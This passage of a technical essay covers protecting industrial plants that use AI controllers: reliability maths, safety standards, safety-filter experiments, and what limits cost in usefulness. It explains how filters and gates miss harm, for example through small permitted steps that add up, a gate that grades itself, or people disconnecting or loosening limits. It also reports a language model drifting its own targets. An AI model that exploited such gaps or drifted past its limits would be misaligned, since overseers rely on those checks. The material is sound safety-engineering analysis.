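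The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. GE Digital's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a manual for plant-safety software, therefore counts a safeguard as an independent layer only if it doesn't depend on the other safeguards or on the event that started the problem. If the alarm and the trip share a thermometer with a 0.5% chance of being stuck, that fault alone causes 0.0005 accidents a year, five times the calculated total. Layers can also share a resource. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, warns that agents delegating tasks to one another may promise the same reserve twice, leaving less available than they promised.

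Software guards around an AI often have this problem. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives illustrative success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for three guards on a care robot run by a language model. If the guards failed independently, all three would fail together about 4 times in 10,000, much less often than the reactor's trip. But if they all relied on one camera that missed a person 1 time in 100, they would fail together at least that often.

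The calculation can also start from a failure of the AI itself. CISA and its partners advise owners to update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail. Under IEC 61511, unless owners build an ordinary control system to the standard, they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. They also may not claim that a protection layer inside it reduces risk by more than a factor of ten. A better AI may therefore improve production without reducing the independent protection that the calculation requires.

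### How often a device fails when needed

A shut-off valve may stay open for years, and nobody will notice that it has jammed until a test or an emergency. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of such hidden dangerous failures and $T$ the time between tests. At time $t$ after a test, the chance that the device has failed is about $\lambda t$. The average over the whole interval is

$$P_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

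With 0.02 failures a year and yearly tests, this gives 0.01. If the staff skip every other test, it doubles to 0.02.

A second device helps, but some faults disable both. For example, a technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly, or the same dirt may block both pipes. If $\beta$ is the share of failures with a common cause, a pair in which either device can trip the plant has a failure probability of about

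$$P_{\text{either of two}} = \frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda T]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta \lambda T}{2}.$$

With $\beta$ at 5%, this is 0.00012 + 0.0005, or about 0.0006. Common causes account for four-fifths of the total. In two-out-of-three voting, the plant trips when any two of three devices signal a trip. Three pairs of failures can defeat this arrangement, so the first term is three times as large and the total is about 0.0009.

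Both results depend heavily on $\beta$. The Siemens design is based on an assumed $\beta$ of 10%. With that value, the failure probability rises to 0.0011 for the pair and 0.0013 for the voting design, so both drop from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 2 range. Buying the second sensor from another manufacturer, or having another technician calibrate it, may therefore help more than adding a third sensor of the same kind.

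The failure probabilities of the sensors, logic and valves add up, because the failure of any of them defeats the function. Suppose the logic unit has a failure probability of 0.0001, and the one sensor and one valve have 0.01 each. The total is about 0.02, twice the limit for the reactor's trip. Using three voting sensors reduces the total only to 0.011, because the single valve still contributes 0.01. Adding a second cooling valve, so that either valve can cool the reactor, reduces it to about 0.0016.

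### The price of false trips

A protection device can also fail by tripping the plant when there is no danger. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. If either of two sensors can trip the plant, there are about twice as many spurious trips as with one sensor. With voting, one faulty sensor can't trip the plant alone. If staff repair a faulty sensor within a day, two independent false signals overlap less than once in 20,000 years, so nearly all the remaining spurious trips come from false signals with a common cause. If 5% of false signals have a common cause, they trip the plant 0.0025 times a year.

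Suppose each trip costs $200,000 in lost production and spoiled product, and each sensor costs $5,000 a year to own and test. The designs then compare as follows:

| Sensors | Chance of failing when needed | Spurious trips per year | Yearly cost of trips | Yearly cost including sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0100 | 0.05 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Two, either can trip | 0.0006 | 0.10 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
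| Two, both must agree | 0.0195 | 0.0025 | $500 | $10,500 |
| Three, two must agree | 0.0009 | 0.0025 | $500 | $15,500 |

The cheapest design is the most dangerous, because either sensor can prevent a needed trip. Voting among three sensors costs about the same as a single sensor and is more than ten times less likely to fail when needed. It protects slightly less than the pair in which either sensor can trip, but avoids almost all the spurious trips. The third sensor pays for itself once a spurious trip costs more than about $50,000. In a robot cell that restarts within a minute, a spurious trip costs far less, so the pair in which either sensor can trip is usually the better choice.

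The calculation leaves out the danger of restarting after each spurious trip, so the pair's advantage in safety may be smaller than it looks.

### How an AI can overload the protection

How often accidents happen depends on how reliable the protection system is and how often the plant needs it. Engineers call each occasion when the plant needs protection a demand. An AI that saves energy or raises output often does so by running the plant closer to a limit, which can increase the number of demands even if the AI never malfunctions.

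Suppose the example reactor's trip acts at 90 °C, and an AI raises the normal temperature from 80 to 82 °C to speed up production. If the cooling fails at 80 °C, the operator has the three minutes needed to restore it. At 82 °C, the alarm would have to sound during normal running to give the operator three minutes, so the operator no longer counts as a layer of protection. The trip previously had to act only on the one cooling failure in ten that the operator missed, or 0.01 demands a year. It now has to act on all of them, or 0.1 demands a year. With the improved trip, whose failure probability is 0.0016, the accident frequency rises from 0.000016 to 0.00016 a year. This exceeds the company's limit of 0.0001, even though no part of the protection system has changed.

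Ordinary temperature swings can matter even more. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the temperature rises through its average $\nu_0$ times a year, it rises past a trip point $d$ degrees above the average at a rate of

$$\nu = \nu_0 \, e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Suppose the temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C and rises past its average five times a day. With an average of 80 °C, the swings would cause a trip about once in 150 years. At 82 °C, they would cause one about every 20 months, or 90 times as often. If the reactor overheated whenever the trip failed, running at 82 °C would cause nearly 0.001 accidents a year, about ten times the limit. The trips would also cost over $120,000 a year, which might cancel the gain from running hotter. Real swings rarely follow a bell curve so far from the average, so these numbers only illustrate how steeply demands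 on the protection system can rise.

A good controller also reduces the swings. If the AI cuts the standard deviation from 2 to 1.6 °C, it can run at 82 °C with no more trips from swings than before. This increases output without losing safety, except when the cooling fails, because a steadier reactor heats up just as fast. To allow for that, the owner could test the sensors and valves every six months instead of every year, which would add to the cost of running hotter. The trip's failure probability would then fall to about 0.0007 and the accident frequency to 0.00007, below the limit again.

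Owners should therefore repeat the LOPA before giving an AI a wider range, then count demands while it runs. Because trips are rare, they should also count how often the temperature passes a lower mark, such as 86 °C. A sudden increase would show within weeks that the AI is using up the margin.

If the plant needs its protection many times a year, multiplying demands by the average failure probability overstates the danger. Suppose a single device has an average failure probability of 0.01 and fails 0.02 times a year. Each failure can cause at most one accident before someone notices it, so the device allows at most 0.02 accidents a year, but multiplying its failure probability by ten demands a year gives 0.1. The standards therefore rate frequently used functions by their failures per hour.

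### Can AI perform a safety function?

The main argument for using AI in the protection system itself is that conventional protection can be too crude. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much, and that AI which recognises people could avoid this. AI might also detect dangers that a simple sensor can't. In a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk. He adds that he might one day have to explain why he hadn't used it.

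The case against using AI for protection is strongest where a simple device already works. A float switch needs no training data, and engineers can list most of the ways it fails. Koelemij argues that protection must stay deterministic and separate from adaptive systems, so that an AI is never both optimiser and protector. *A-CPES* keeps AI agents out of protection loops that act within milliseconds or seconds, because these need predictable behaviour that engineers can test in advance. It finds agents most useful for decisions that take minutes to days. These arguments are convincing for protection that relies on measuring temperature, pressure or level, but weaker for protection that must recognise a person, where the alternative to AI may be a fence or a much slower robot.

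Letting the AI overrule a conventional scanner to prevent needless stops reduces safety, even when the AI is as good as the scanner. Suppose the scanner and an AI camera each miss one person in 100, independently. If either can stop the robot, the system misses about one person in 10,000. If the AI can overrule the scanner, so that the robot stops only when both detect someone, the system misses about one in 50.

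Even very rare false alarms add up, though. A camera that checks ten pictures a second and wrongly detects a person in one picture in a million will stop the robot almost once a day.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) examines a more limited role, in which a verified safety layer uses the output of one AI function while guarding against errors in another. It proves that the original guarantee still holds if the two functions are independent. For example, a self-driving car's safety layer may use AI lane detection while guarding against errors in a different function. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the lane detection itself. In a plant, two AI functions that share a camera or training data may not be independent.

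Standards bodies are moving towards allowing some AI in safety functions, but the rules aren't finished. Voting on the first part of IEC 61508's third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027. The draft of that part covers AI that engineers can check with existing safety methods. It also covers AI that needs additional methods, if developers meet the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469. It doesn't list AI for which no adequate methods exist, but BSI's draft of the software part does.

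TS 22440 isn't ready either. Its first part will set requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional protection around an AI, according to the German standards body DIN. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. Kurzidem and colleagues write that current standards apply the same rules to AI as to ordinary software but include few methods for meeting them, and that developers can't yet apply TS 22440.

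Certified products do exist. The Czech company Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its AI camera, NeuraSafe, had met SIL 1, which it called a world first for a camera sensor of this kind. The camera can stop a machine when a person enters a critical zone. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník reports that TÜV, a testing organisation, issued the certificate, and that the system can also slow a robot when someone enters an outer zone. This shows that AI can pass a safety assessment, but only at the lowest level. The announcement includes no figure for how often the camera misses people, which is what a buyer would most need to know.

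Other certificates are less relevant here. The German company LUIS had an AI camera for construction machines certified in March 2025, but under the construction industry's own test principles, which is not the same as a SIL rating. An ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair (2026) is certified for use in functions up to SIL 2, one level higher than Invanta's camera, but the company doesn't present it as AI.

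## Checking whether the limits make the plant safer

A proof about a filter or a certificate for a protection system covers only the conditions that somebody wrote down. To test whether limits prevent harm in practice, researchers count how often a system breaks a safety rule with and without the limits. Violations usually fall sharply when the limits are in place, but nearly all of these counts come from simulations, and restricted systems have failed in ways that such counts would miss.

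### Violations with and without limits

Oh and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car that learned two tasks. In one, it had to reach a goal inside a walled square without touching any of four pillars, and in the other, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing the walls. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which set the program's starting values and the car's starting positions. They counted every collision and crossing over the first 100,000 steps of the goal task and the first 150,000 of the circle task.

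The filter that simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback before allowing an action had no violations in either task with any seed. The filter that relied only on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two learning methods that had no filter. The researchers tried several thresholds for this network and kept the best one for each task, so the filter might do worse on a task it had not been tuned for.

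In an older benchmark, from 2022, Krasowski and colleagues used a pendulum and a drone that flew in a vertical plane. They combined replacement, projection and masking with five learning algorithms and ran each combination with ten seeds. None of the filtered programs broke a limit, while the unfiltered ones repeatedly did as they learned to fly the drone. The simulated disturbances never exceeded the range the researchers had assumed when calculating the safe set, so a violation would have meant a mistake in the proof or the code. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the software than about how drones behave in real wind.

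Later tests used filters that can make mistakes. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, simulated a car overtaking another while a third approached. They trained five networks as filters, differing only in their random starting values. *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026) converted a person's fast punching movements into robot poses and counted how often the robot's arms would hit its own body. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, cut a power line in a simulated grid and measured how long a learned controller kept the grid running. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, simulated a robot hand pressing a button beside parts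 it was not supposed to touch.

| Test | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, 50 runs | 23 crashes or departures from the road | 1 to 11, depending on the network |
| Robot copying punches | Self-collision in nearly half of poses | About 1.3% of poses |
| Grid after a line failure, 20 runs | Collapse after 50 of 200 steps on average | 158 of 200 steps on average |
| Pressing a button, 9 runs | 4 runs with forbidden contact | None |

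The reductions are large, but most of these filters still let some failures through. The filter that Zhang and colleagues built for a humanoid robot had a safety rate of 99.95% in a simulated walking task. If that means one unsafe walk in 2,000, a robot that made 100 walks a day would have an unsafe one about every three weeks. Eisele and colleagues, whose program learns its filter from data, still had some failures during training, though they report at least a hundred times fewer than with established safe-learning methods.

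The size of a reduction also depends on what the restricted system is compared with. Tabbara and colleagues designed their unfiltered controller to drive straight ahead without avoiding the other cars, so it predictably crashed in nearly half of the runs. A plant owner's realistic alternative to a restricted AI is usually the old control rules or a human operator, but no test in the table includes either.

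Limits can also look useless in a test that is too easy. On a larger grid, Malik found that the learned controller survived all 200 steps without a filter, and the grid's most heavily loaded line peaked at 88% of its limit. There was nothing for a filter to prevent, so the test couldn't show whether one would help in an emergency.

### What the simulations leave out

*When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that the classical guarantees for safety filters usually assume a known model and a well-specified set of failures. A simulation can satisfy both assumptions automatically, because the programmer defines what counts as a failure and the filter can make its predictions with the same simulator that produces the result. In a real plant, the model is always somewhat wrong and the list of failures may be incomplete. Yet only a handful of the 47 studies that Krasowski and colleagues surveyed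 included a physical test.

Liu and colleagues tested their filter on a real humanoid robot, which stood in front of two electrical switches on a wall. An operator in a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arms. In each of 12 rounds, the operator tried to work one switch with a tool on the robot's wrist, then deliberately moved the tool towards the other. The filter had to keep the tool at least 5 centimetres from the wrong switch.

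The robot never operated the wrong switch, and it completed the intended operation in 10 of the 12 rounds. In the other two, the operator had changed the target to a switch that the tool could not properly reach from where the robot stood. The arm's measured position crossed the 5-centimetre boundary by less than a millimetre, because the arm lagged behind its commands. This is good evidence that the filter works on real hardware with real delays. But the robot stood in only two positions, a person chose its movements, and the switches carried no current, so the test doesn't cover an AI that finds unusual movements or a switch that can produce an electric arc.

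*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) used a simulation closer to a chemical plant. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the two products of a distillation column. A gate copied the state of the column, simulated the next 30 minutes under the proposed targets and checked the result against nine limits. If the simulation broke any of them, the gate kept the last targets it had accepted.

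The gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked every one that counted as unsafe. Rosenthal warns that this 100% rate is not a real achievement, because the gate's own prediction determined which proposals counted as unsafe. A proposal that led to trouble only after 30 minutes, or only in combination with later ones, counted as safe. An independent test would measure what eventually happened to the column, preferably in a more detailed simulator than the one inside the gate.

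### Dangers nobody listed

A filter allows anything that its rules don't mention. In one version of the button test, Liu and colleagues lifted the limits on touching the whole button assembly, because the robot had to touch the button. The index finger pressed it correctly, but in some runs the middle finger pushed against the surrounding guard with a force of 8 to 9 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The filter did not intervene because the permission also covered the guard. Limiting the permission to contact between one fingertip and the button itself solved the problem.

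The example reactor could have a similar gap. A filter that only keeps the temperature below 90 °C would not stop an AI from overcooling the reactor, which can let unreacted material build up. The log would show no violations until that material reacted and pushed the temperature over the limit. Counting violations of the existing limits can't reveal a missing limit, so engineers should also examine what the AI does when the plant is well within them.

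### Wrong models and faulty sensors

In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues tested how much sensor error a learned controller could tolerate. They simulated a submarine cooling loop that had no working pumps, so the water circulated only because hot water rises. Eight heaters stood in for the reactor, and the controller switched them on and off to produce as much heat as possible without exceeding a temperature limit. The controller was penalised for overheating during training but had no separate filter.

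The program was trained with temperature readings that could be wrong by 1 °C, with the errors chosen to leave it as unsure as possible about what to do. After an initial adjustment, it still kept the loop below the limit when the errors reached 4 °C, but larger errors made the loop overheat. An owner can compare the error at which control fails in such a test with the error that the plant's sensors can develop between calibrations.

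An inaccurate model can stop a system from doing its task before it makes the system unsafe. When Liu and colleagues moved the simulated button panel 3 centimetres sideways without updating the filter's map, the robot still pressed the button. When they rotated the panel by 5 degrees, the robot completed its movements but missed the button. It touched nothing it shouldn't have, so the run had no violations by the usual count. If the button had been an emergency stop, missing it would have been dangerous.

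A wrong sensor reading contributed to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which the CSB investigated. While restarting a distillation tower, operators pumped liquid in for about three hours with the outlet closed. The level sensor worked only near the bottom of the tower. It showed a level below 3 metres and falling while the liquid rose to about 48 metres in the 52-metre tower. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed, the escaping vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. No AI was involved, but a filter that relied on the same sensor would have allowed all of the inflow.

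### Permitted steps that add up

MCAS, a piece of flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX, involved no machine learning. It moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and it could do this repeatedly. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis for the US aviation regulator listed a limit of 0.6 degrees of tail movement. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half of the full nose-down travel. The US transportation department's inspector general found in 2020 that key certification engineers at the regulator did not know about the change.

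Even the larger figure understated what MCAS could do, because it limited each activation and not the total. Pilots could move the tail back with switches on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could act again from the tail's new position. Two full activations without a correction would use up nearly all the tail's travel. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots countered it repeatedly before losing control. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

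Boeing had relied on the pilots as the fallback. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of how pilots handled an unwanted MCAS activation left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots in the accidents faced those alarms at the same time. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and lets MCAS act only once for each event, which limits the total adjustment as well as each individual step.

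Rosenthal found a similar build-up in the distillation column. After the inflow rose by 20%, the products drifted from their required purity. In six of ten runs without the gate, the language model began to propose whatever purity the column had drifted to as its new target, so the drift continued. In one case, the bottom product reached 69% impurity when it should have had 1%.

The gate did not stop the early drift, because each small change passed all nine checks. It began blocking proposals only when the impurity neared its limit of about 3%, and then held the impurity there. By then the fallback, which was the last accepted target, had drifted too. The model eventually proposed returning to the correct purity, but the gate blocked that too, because it predicted that such a large change would require an impossible flow. The gate prevented a much larger deviation, but it also kept the column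 from recovering.

A one-line change to the model's instructions prevented the drift in all ten runs. This remedy is simple, but it depends on the model following the instruction. A limit on how far the targets may move from the required purity would not depend on the model in this way, and neither would a fallback that returned to the required purity in small steps.

### Fallbacks that cause harm

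A filter that intervenes more often is not necessarily safer. In the overtaking test, the worst of the five networks was the most cautious, and Tabbara and colleagues attribute its 11 failures to this caution. It handed control to the fallback when the other cars were still far away. The fallback had learned mainly from situations close to a crash, so it sometimes behaved unpredictably in other situations. Widening a safety margin can therefore give the fallback control in conditions where nobody has tested it.

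Doing nothing can also be a poor fallback. In one description of the power-grid filter, Malik replaces each blocked action with no action. But when a line fails, the current it carried moves to other lines, and doing nothing leaves any overload in place. This may be why the grid's most heavily loaded line still reached 1.14 times its limit with the filter, compared with 1.21 without it. Malik also describes a search for a corrective action, so this explanation is uncertain. A different version of the controller, which chose from a short list of broader actions, kept the peak load at 0.85 times the limit and needed the filter only about once in every four runs.

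Even a simple retreat needs checking. Liu and colleagues had the robot's arm return to its starting pose when its tool came too close to the wrong switch, and the filter did not check that movement. At one position they considered for the robot, the starting pose was 4.92 centimetres from the wrong switch, just inside the forbidden zone. They moved the robot back, which put one of the switches out of reach.

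Sometimes the right fallback for one machine is wrong for the whole plant. Montana and colleagues give the example of a submarine whose reactor shuts down after losing a coolant pump. The shutdown protects the reactor but cuts off the vessel's main source of power. They wanted the AI to keep the reactor running at low output so that the crew would not have to choose between protecting the reactor and keeping power.

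At Texas City, the corrective action contributed to the accident. When the operators finally opened the tower's outlet, the hot liquid flowing out passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in, which made the contents of the overfull tower boil and swell. Opening the outlet when the level is high is a sensible rule for most tanks, and an engineer could easily have made it the fallback. But at that point, it would have been safer to stop the inflow and the heating.

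### People who work around the limits

A limit doesn't protect anyone while it is switched off. In a survey published in 2006, Germany's statutory accident insurers estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or for some jobs. These devices include guards that stop the machine when someone opens them. Workers bypassed them mainly because the machines were faster or more convenient to use that way, especially for setting up and clearing faults.

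Even occasional bypassing can reduce a safety device's reliability more than the device's own faults do. If an interlock fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, but staff bypass it 5% of the time, its real chance of failing is about 0.051. That is about fifty times the design figure, and a better interlock would barely change it.

A looser limit may protect people better than a strict one that they resent and switch off. If a strict limit prevents 99% of accidents while it is on, but staff switch it off 20% of the time, it prevents about 79% overall. A looser limit that prevents 90% while it is on, and is off 2% of the time, prevents about 88%. These figures assume that accidents are equally likely with the limit on or off, but people often bypass a limit for awkward jobs, which may be the most dangerous ones.

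Limits on an AI create similar temptations. An engineer may widen a bound to stop an alarm, or give a language-model agent a more general tool because the narrow one keeps rejecting its requests. In one round of the robot test, the filter's geometry calculation failed and froze the arm for 61 seconds, until the operator requested a manual return. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a freeze has no time limit and no automatic recovery. A researcher can tolerate one such freeze, but someone who operates switches all day would soon look for a way to turn the filter off.

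### What a clean record proves

Plant owners often cite a period without incidents as evidence of safety. If incidents happen at random at a steady rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $n$ years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the statistical rule of three, an owner whose plant has run for ten years without an incident can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.3 a year (three divided by ten), or about one every three years. To show that the example reactor meets its limit of one accident in 10,000 years, the owner would need 30,000 years without one. Combining the records of 100 identical reactors would reduce this to 300 years, provided they all ran the same version of the AI.

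Showing an improvement also takes a long time. Suppose a plant averaged one incident every ten years under its old rules, then runs for ten years with a restricted AI and has none. Even if the AI changed nothing, the chance of ten years without an incident would be $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The plant would have to run for thirty years without an incident to bring that chance down to 5%.

The same rule works for trials. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ of about $3/N$ when $N$ is large. For the 12 rounds with the real robot, the exact bound is 22%. Twelve rounds without a failure are therefore compatible with a robot that operates the wrong switch in one round out of five, although the measured distances make this much less likely than it would seem from the count alone.

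A theorem by Tabbara and colleagues extends the calculation to trials with some failures. Their best network failed once in 50 runs, or 2%, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 9%. Choosing the best of five networks after seeing the results also biases its measured failure rate downward. All these bounds assume that future conditions resemble the tested ones, and a change of season, raw material or software can break that assumption.

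### Tests that reveal more

Engineers can simulate dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to happen. In the example reactor, the cooling fails once every ten years. To keep accidents below one in 10,000 years, the AI, its limits and the protection system must together mishandle fewer than one cooling failure in 1,000. A simulator can produce 3,000 cooling failures in a few days. If the reactor doesn't overheat in any of them, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate of mishandled failures is below one in 1,000. This result depends on how well the simulator matches the reactor and on whether the simulated failures vary as much as real ones would, but engineers can investigate both.

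Montana and colleagues used fault injection to test their cooling loop, first tilting the simulated submarine by 35 degrees and then reducing the cooling from one heat exchanger. The program responded to both faults by switching off heaters. A fuller test would also freeze sensors at plausible values, slow down valves and delay messages. It would combine faults too, since a frozen sensor is most dangerous when something else goes wrong. Engineers should inject each fault with the filter on and off to measure how much the filter contributes.

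The starting conditions matter too. Oh and colleagues always started their car where it could still avoid a crash, as their proof requires. Zhang and colleagues also started some tests in states where no action could prevent a violation, and measured how severe the violation became. A fault can put a plant in such a state, so both kinds of test are useful. Engineers should also test the fallback from every part of the range where the filter might activate it, including calm conditions far from any limit.

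If an operator is the fallback, the operator also needs testing under realistic conditions. A simulated emergency should start without warning and include the alarms, misleading readings and phone calls of a real one. Testers should record how long the operator takes to do the right thing, since the reactor calculation depends on that time.

Engineers can also check the AI for dangerous behavior that has not yet caused trouble. Montana and colleagues trained a decision tree, a set of simple if-then rules, to imitate their program, and it chose the same action up to 97% of the time. The rules showed that the program would switch on all the heaters if one side of the loop were much hotter than the other. Such a large difference was physically impossible in the simulation, so no ordinary test would have revealed this behavior. The engineers could then check whether a blocked pipe or a faulty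 sensor might produce such a reading. The tree can't replace a test of the program itself, because the decisions on which the two differ may include the most important ones.

Once the plant is running, a log of overrides gives much faster feedback than a count of accidents. If the filter went from overriding 1% of the chiller program's 288 daily decisions to overriding 3%, overrides would rise from about three a day to nine, and an engineer would notice within a week. Each entry should record what the AI requested, what the filter did instead, which limit applied and what happened next.

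The total number of interventions can be badly misleading if it is read as a count of prevented hazards. Rosenthal recorded 590 interventions by the gate. In 318 of them, it replaced a poor target with the required purity. In another 221, it blocked the required purity and then substituted the same value, which changed nothing. The remaining 51 ended the run because the gate had not yet accepted any target to fall back on. Most interventions happened because the required purity of one product lay exactly on a limit, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. The limits involved concerned product quality, not physical danger.

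Override rates also depend on the task. Liu and colleagues found that the filter changed 8% of the operator's commands when the robot stood in one place and 27% in another, probably because the second position was closer to the wall and the wrong switch. Comparisons between two versions of an AI therefore need to test both under the same conditions.

If a log shows no overrides, the AI may be behaving well, or somebody may have disconnected the filter. Engineers can check which by regularly disconnecting the output to the equipment, sending the filter a command it should block, and confirming that the filter blocks it.

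## Measuring how much usefulness the limits cost

A log of overrides shows how often the limits change the AI's decisions, but not how much usefulness is lost as a result. If the AI requests chilled water at 53 °F and a limit holds it to 52 °F, the plant may lose some energy savings or none. To measure the loss, engineers have to compare the plant's performance under its current limits with its performance under looser ones. The best-known trials of AI in cooling plants did not make this comparison.

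### Three separate costs

Limits can reduce usefulness in three ways. They forbid some profitable actions that are unsafe. They also forbid some safe actions, because most limits are broader than the danger requires. And overriding the AI's actions can make it learn more slowly or run the equipment jerkily.

Let $J_{\text{free}}$ be the best result that any controller could achieve without limits, $J_{\text{safe}}$ the best that a controller could achieve with safe actions only, $J_{\text{lim}}$ the best possible within the plant's actual limits, and $J_{\text{AI}}$ what the AI really achieves. If the limits allow only safe actions, then

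$$J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{AI}} = (J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{safe}}) + (J_{\text{safe}} - J_{\text{lim}}) + (J_{\text{lim}} - J_{\text{AI}}).$$

Suppose a cooling plant uses 100 megawatt-hours a day under its old rules. A controller without limits could run it on 80, the best safe controller on 84, and the best controller within the actual limits on 87. The AI uses 90. Of the 10 megawatt-hours it uses beyond the unlimited controller, 4 are needed to avoid danger, 3 result from limits that are coarser than safety requires, and 3 result from the AI's own shortcomings. The owner's meter shows the AI's 10% saving but not this breakdown.

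A safety limit can seem to reduce usefulness by an absurd amount if the comparison is a controller that doesn't do its job. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated cooling plant with a set of practice tasks. In the simplest task, the AI chooses how many chillers to run and temperatures don't matter, so the best choice is none. In the next task, the AI must run at least one chiller, and the best choice is one. The limit therefore raises energy use by everything that chiller consumes, but only compared with a plant that cools nothing.

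A real controller falls short of the best possible one even without limits, so only the extra shortfall under the limits counts. That extra shortfall can be negative, because a smaller set of actions is easier to search. Frequent switching between the AI and its fallback can also make a valve swing back and forth and wear out sooner. A score based only on energy, like the one in the chiller trials, leaves out the repair.

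### The no-loss theorem

Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that an AI that learns with a perfect filter on its actions, and keeps the filter after training, can eventually do as well as the best controller that takes only safe actions. Many researchers had believed that filtering an AI's actions during training limits how good the AI can become.

A perfect filter changes only unsafe actions. The theorem also assumes that each training run starts in the safe set, and that the plant's behaviour, the scoring and the filter stay the same over time. The score for each step must be bounded, and the learning method must be one that would find the best controller on an ordinary problem without a filter.

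The proof is short. Let $V(s)$ be the highest total score the AI can expect from state $s$, where a factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later scores count for less. If the filter turns a proposed action $a$ into $\phi(s,a)$, and $r$ is the score for one step, then

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A} \big\{ r(s, \phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the filtered action. The AI may propose anything in $A$, but what comes out of the filter is always a safe action, and every safe action can come out. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action:

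$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\}.$$

This is the equation for the best safe controller. It has only one solution, so the two scores are equal. If imperfect training leaves the AI within a small amount of the best score possible with the filter, its score is also within that amount of the best safe controller's.

Under the theorem, the filtered AI can still score lower than an unrestricted controller. If the example reactor produced more at 95 °C, where it is too late to restore failed cooling, the best safe controller would lose that extra output, and so would the filtered AI. The theorem excludes losses from coarse limits by assuming a filter that has none, and losses from imperfect learning by allowing unlimited training. With a stricter filter, the same reasoning shows only that the AI can learn the best behaviour the filter permits,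 and more training can't recover the performance lost to the added restrictions.

The assumption that nothing changes also fails in real plants. Luo and colleagues found that dirt and mineral scale made the chillers less efficient over months, that cleaning restored their efficiency at once, and that temperature sensors drifted until someone recalibrated them. An AI in such a plant never finishes learning, and the theorem doesn't show how far it will lag behind the changes.

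The tests on a simulated car measured returns (total scores per run) as well as violations. On the task of reaching a goal, the filter that simulated its fallback and the filter that relied on a neural network led to nearly identical returns. CPO, an established method that keeps the average number of violations within a set limit, scored much lower in the same training time but caught up with more training. On the task of circling at speed, the AI trained with the simulating filter learned fastest and finished with a clearly higher return than the others. The AI trained with the neural-network filter, the ordinary learner without a filter and the fully trained CPO all ended with about the same return.

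These results support the claim that a good filter need not reduce an AI's performance, and the circling task shows that it can help. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the car from wasting practice on attempts that ended at the wall. But the tests can't show how much performance an AI gives up by avoiding danger. The learner without a filter lost the rest of its run whenever it hit something, so it also had a strong incentive to stay safe. The circle also lay inside the walls, so crossing them gave a car no advantage.

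### The chiller trials

The trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane are a good model for measuring what an AI saves, though they didn't measure how much its limits reduced those savings. Each of the two tests lasted three months and covered both cool and warm weather. The AI and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days, and because a week has an odd number of days, each controller got every day of the week equally often. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still reacting to the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

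The AI saved 9% and 13% in the two trials and kept to the limits on measurements about as often as the old rules did. Engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials, so the AI might save more in an average plant. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that these results come from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

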